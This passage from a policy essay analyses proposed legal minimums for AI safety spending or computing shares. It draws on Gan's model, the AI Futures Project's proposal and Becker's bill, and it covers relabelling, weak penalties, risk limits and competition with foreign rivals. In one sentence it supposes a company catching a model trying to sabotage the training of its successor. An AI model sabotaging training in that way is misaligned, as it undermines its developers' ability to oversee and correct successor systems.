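If the chips can serve customers, taking computing from customers sets the developer back less than taking it from capability research. If they can't, the reverse is true. Capability research also becomes the better source when a developer puts much more of its computing into research, because each percentage point taken away then causes less delay. Gan puts this turning point at about 64% of computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so he concludes that Anthropic should take the computing from capability research. But the 73% also includes safety work and other internal use, so his conclusion is less certain than it appears.

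A minimum for safety alone would let the developer choose what to cut, and it would cut whatever it valued least. A law can narrow that choice through the base it uses to calculate the share. If it required a third of a fixed research budget to go to safety, the money would have to come from capability research. The AI Futures Project's two minimums would narrow the choice further, since customers would get more computing than in Gan's baseline and all the added computing for safety and customers would come from capability research.

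Gan's equation for the speed of research implies that cutting capability research from 50% of computing to 5% would stretch the 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project assumes that its safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing would, which would reduce the period to about 28 months. The first delay, about 15 months, is longer than the 12 months that Gan allows before a rival might overtake the developer, while the second, about 10 months, is shorter. Capability gains from safety research thus make the developer less likely to be overtaken, but only by undoing part of the slowdown that the rule was meant to cause.

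The model also leaves out practical problems with a spending law. In it, the regulator can see how the developer uses its computing and can enforce the required shares, and the developer has no aims of its own. Suppose a law raised the safety share from 5% to a constant level of about 15%, but the developer met a quarter of the increase by relabelling capability research as safety research. Real safety research would get about 12% of computing, and by Gan's formula the gain in learning would be about a fifth smaller than with full compliance. Diminishing returns reduce the loss, but the relabelled computing would also speed up capability research.

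### A developer with a $10 billion research budget

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, 6% of it on safety. Suppose also that when a floor forces the developer to report more safety spending, a quarter of the reported increase is other spending relabelled as safety. The 6% is borrowed from Anthropic's figure for safety's share of its research computing in one week, which may differ from safety's share of spending. The quarter is an assumed round number.

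| $ million | 5% floor | 10% floor | 33% floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety spending | 500 | 1,000 | 3,300 |
| Reported increase from 600 | 0 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Relabelled part of the increase | 0 | 100 | 675 |
| Real increase | 0 | 300 | 2,025 |
| Real safety spending | 600 | 900 | 2,625 |
| Real share of budget | 6% | 9% | 26% |

The 5% floor has no threshold effect on this developer. A developer that started at 2% would have to report another $300 million in safety spending, and its actual safety spending would rise by $225 million.

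The assumed relabelling rate may be too low. Chinese manufacturers relabelled about a quarter of all the research they reported, which made relabelling roughly 70% of the increase. If 70% of the increase in reported safety spending were also relabelling, the 10% floor would add only $120 million of real safety work, and the 33% floor would bring real spending to about 14% of the budget. The higher floor would still fund much more safety research than the lower one, but it would also lead to far more relabelling, nearly $1.9 billion.

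A developer could also meet the floor by shrinking the research budget on which it is calculated. If it moved $4 billion of that budget into "product development", $6 billion would remain, and its existing $600 million of safety spending would satisfy a 10% floor. Training a new model for sale could plausibly count as either research or product development. A floor based on all computing capacity, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would be harder to avoid this way because the total includes computing for products as well as research.

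The effect of a spending minimum depends on the penalty as much as on the percentage. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. If Becker's bill copied that amount and treated a year's shortfall as one violation, the developer would risk a $1 million penalty for skipping $400 million of safety spending. Any increase in safety spending would then have to come from the law's signal or from the embarrassment of publishing a low figure. A pay-or-spend levy would avoid this problem, since the developer would owe the full $400 million if it spent nothing on safety.

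### Spending and risk

Even an honest developer could meet the minimum without making its systems safer. It could use up the computing set aside for safety on thousands of near-identical tests, or study a problem that later turned out not to matter. The AI Futures Project regards computing shares as an imperfect substitute for controlling the risk of catastrophe directly, and would eventually prefer a legal limit on that risk. Outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate how likely each company was to cause a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the estimate below a set level, such as 1% a month.

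Under a risk limit, a company would get credit for precautions that don't count towards a minimum spending share. For example, if a company caught a model trying to sabotage the training of its successor, the best response might be to stop using the model, which would lose a lot of revenue but require hardly any safety spending. A company might also choose a less efficient design that people can understand more easily.

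But nobody has a reliable way to measure such a risk, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A hostile government could also use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a required computing share. The AI Futures Project concedes that a risk limit might not encourage enough long-term safety research, because a company can reduce next month's risk without learning anything useful about later, more powerful systems. A spending floor is better suited to encouraging that research, so the two rules could work together. A government could also pay for specified tests, much as Hong Kong's government pays for safety tasks on building sites.

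### High spenders and a low floor

A low floor might lead the most careful developers to spend less on safety. If the developer in the example reacted to a 5% floor as India's ten most generous large companies reacted to the 2% rule, it would cut its safety spending above the floor by about two thirds, or $67 million. That cut could offset much of the safety spending the floor added at a smaller competitor.

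Whether 5% is low depends on whether it is a share of research computing or of all computing. Anthropic devotes 6% of its research computing to safety, which may be roughly 3.6% of its total computing, so the AI Futures Project's opening minimum of 5% of all computing would require it to do more. Becker's bill could set a minimum of 5% of research computing and not require Anthropic to do more.

The AI Futures Project's plan also makes it harder to mistake 5% for the right amount, because it presents 5% as a first step towards 25%. A developer that expected the increase would have reason to hire and train safety researchers early instead of cutting back. This protection would weaken if the government kept postponing the increase. The only similar safeguard reported for Becker's bill is publication of each developer's spending, and publication did not prevent the cuts in India.

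### Rivals outside the law

American developers could lose ground to foreign ones that had no floor to meet, and how much they lost would depend on the rate. In the example, suppose the total budget stayed the same and the money for any real increase in safety spending was taken from capability research. If research speed responds to money as it does to computing in Gan's model, a 10% floor would slow capability research by less than 2%, and a 33% floor would slow it by about 11%. Foreign competition is therefore a weak reason to reject a 10% floor, but a stronger reason to worry about a 33% floor or the AI Futures Project's full proposal.

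The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because they learn a lot by copying American models and methods. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy, and the United States could speed up again if they came too close. These are the group's judgements, and the argument depends on officials noticing in time that the lead had shrunk. China might also adopt similar rules, though an American minimum for safety spending would give it little direct reason to do so.

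Developers could also avoid a law in one American state by moving work elsewhere. A Californian spending minimum would be harder to avoid if it covered all the research of any developer that sold its models in the state, but this wider scope would give opponents more grounds for a legal challenge.

### Without a floor

The argument for a legal minimum applies even to companies that sincerely want to do safety research, because capability teams and paying customers want the same chips and bring in money sooner. OpenAI's Superalignment team had only a promise to support its claim to chips. With an enforceable minimum, the head of such a team could tell managers that refusing its requests for chips would break the law.

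Even a low floor could therefore be useful. A 5% minimum would not make the developer in the example spend more this year, since it already spends 6%. But if competition became fiercer and its managers wanted to halve safety spending to $300 million, the floor would limit the cut to $100 million, provided the law had a real penalty. Lawmakers would have to weigh this protection against the risk that the developer would treat 5% as enough and make the $100 million cut even without fiercer competition.
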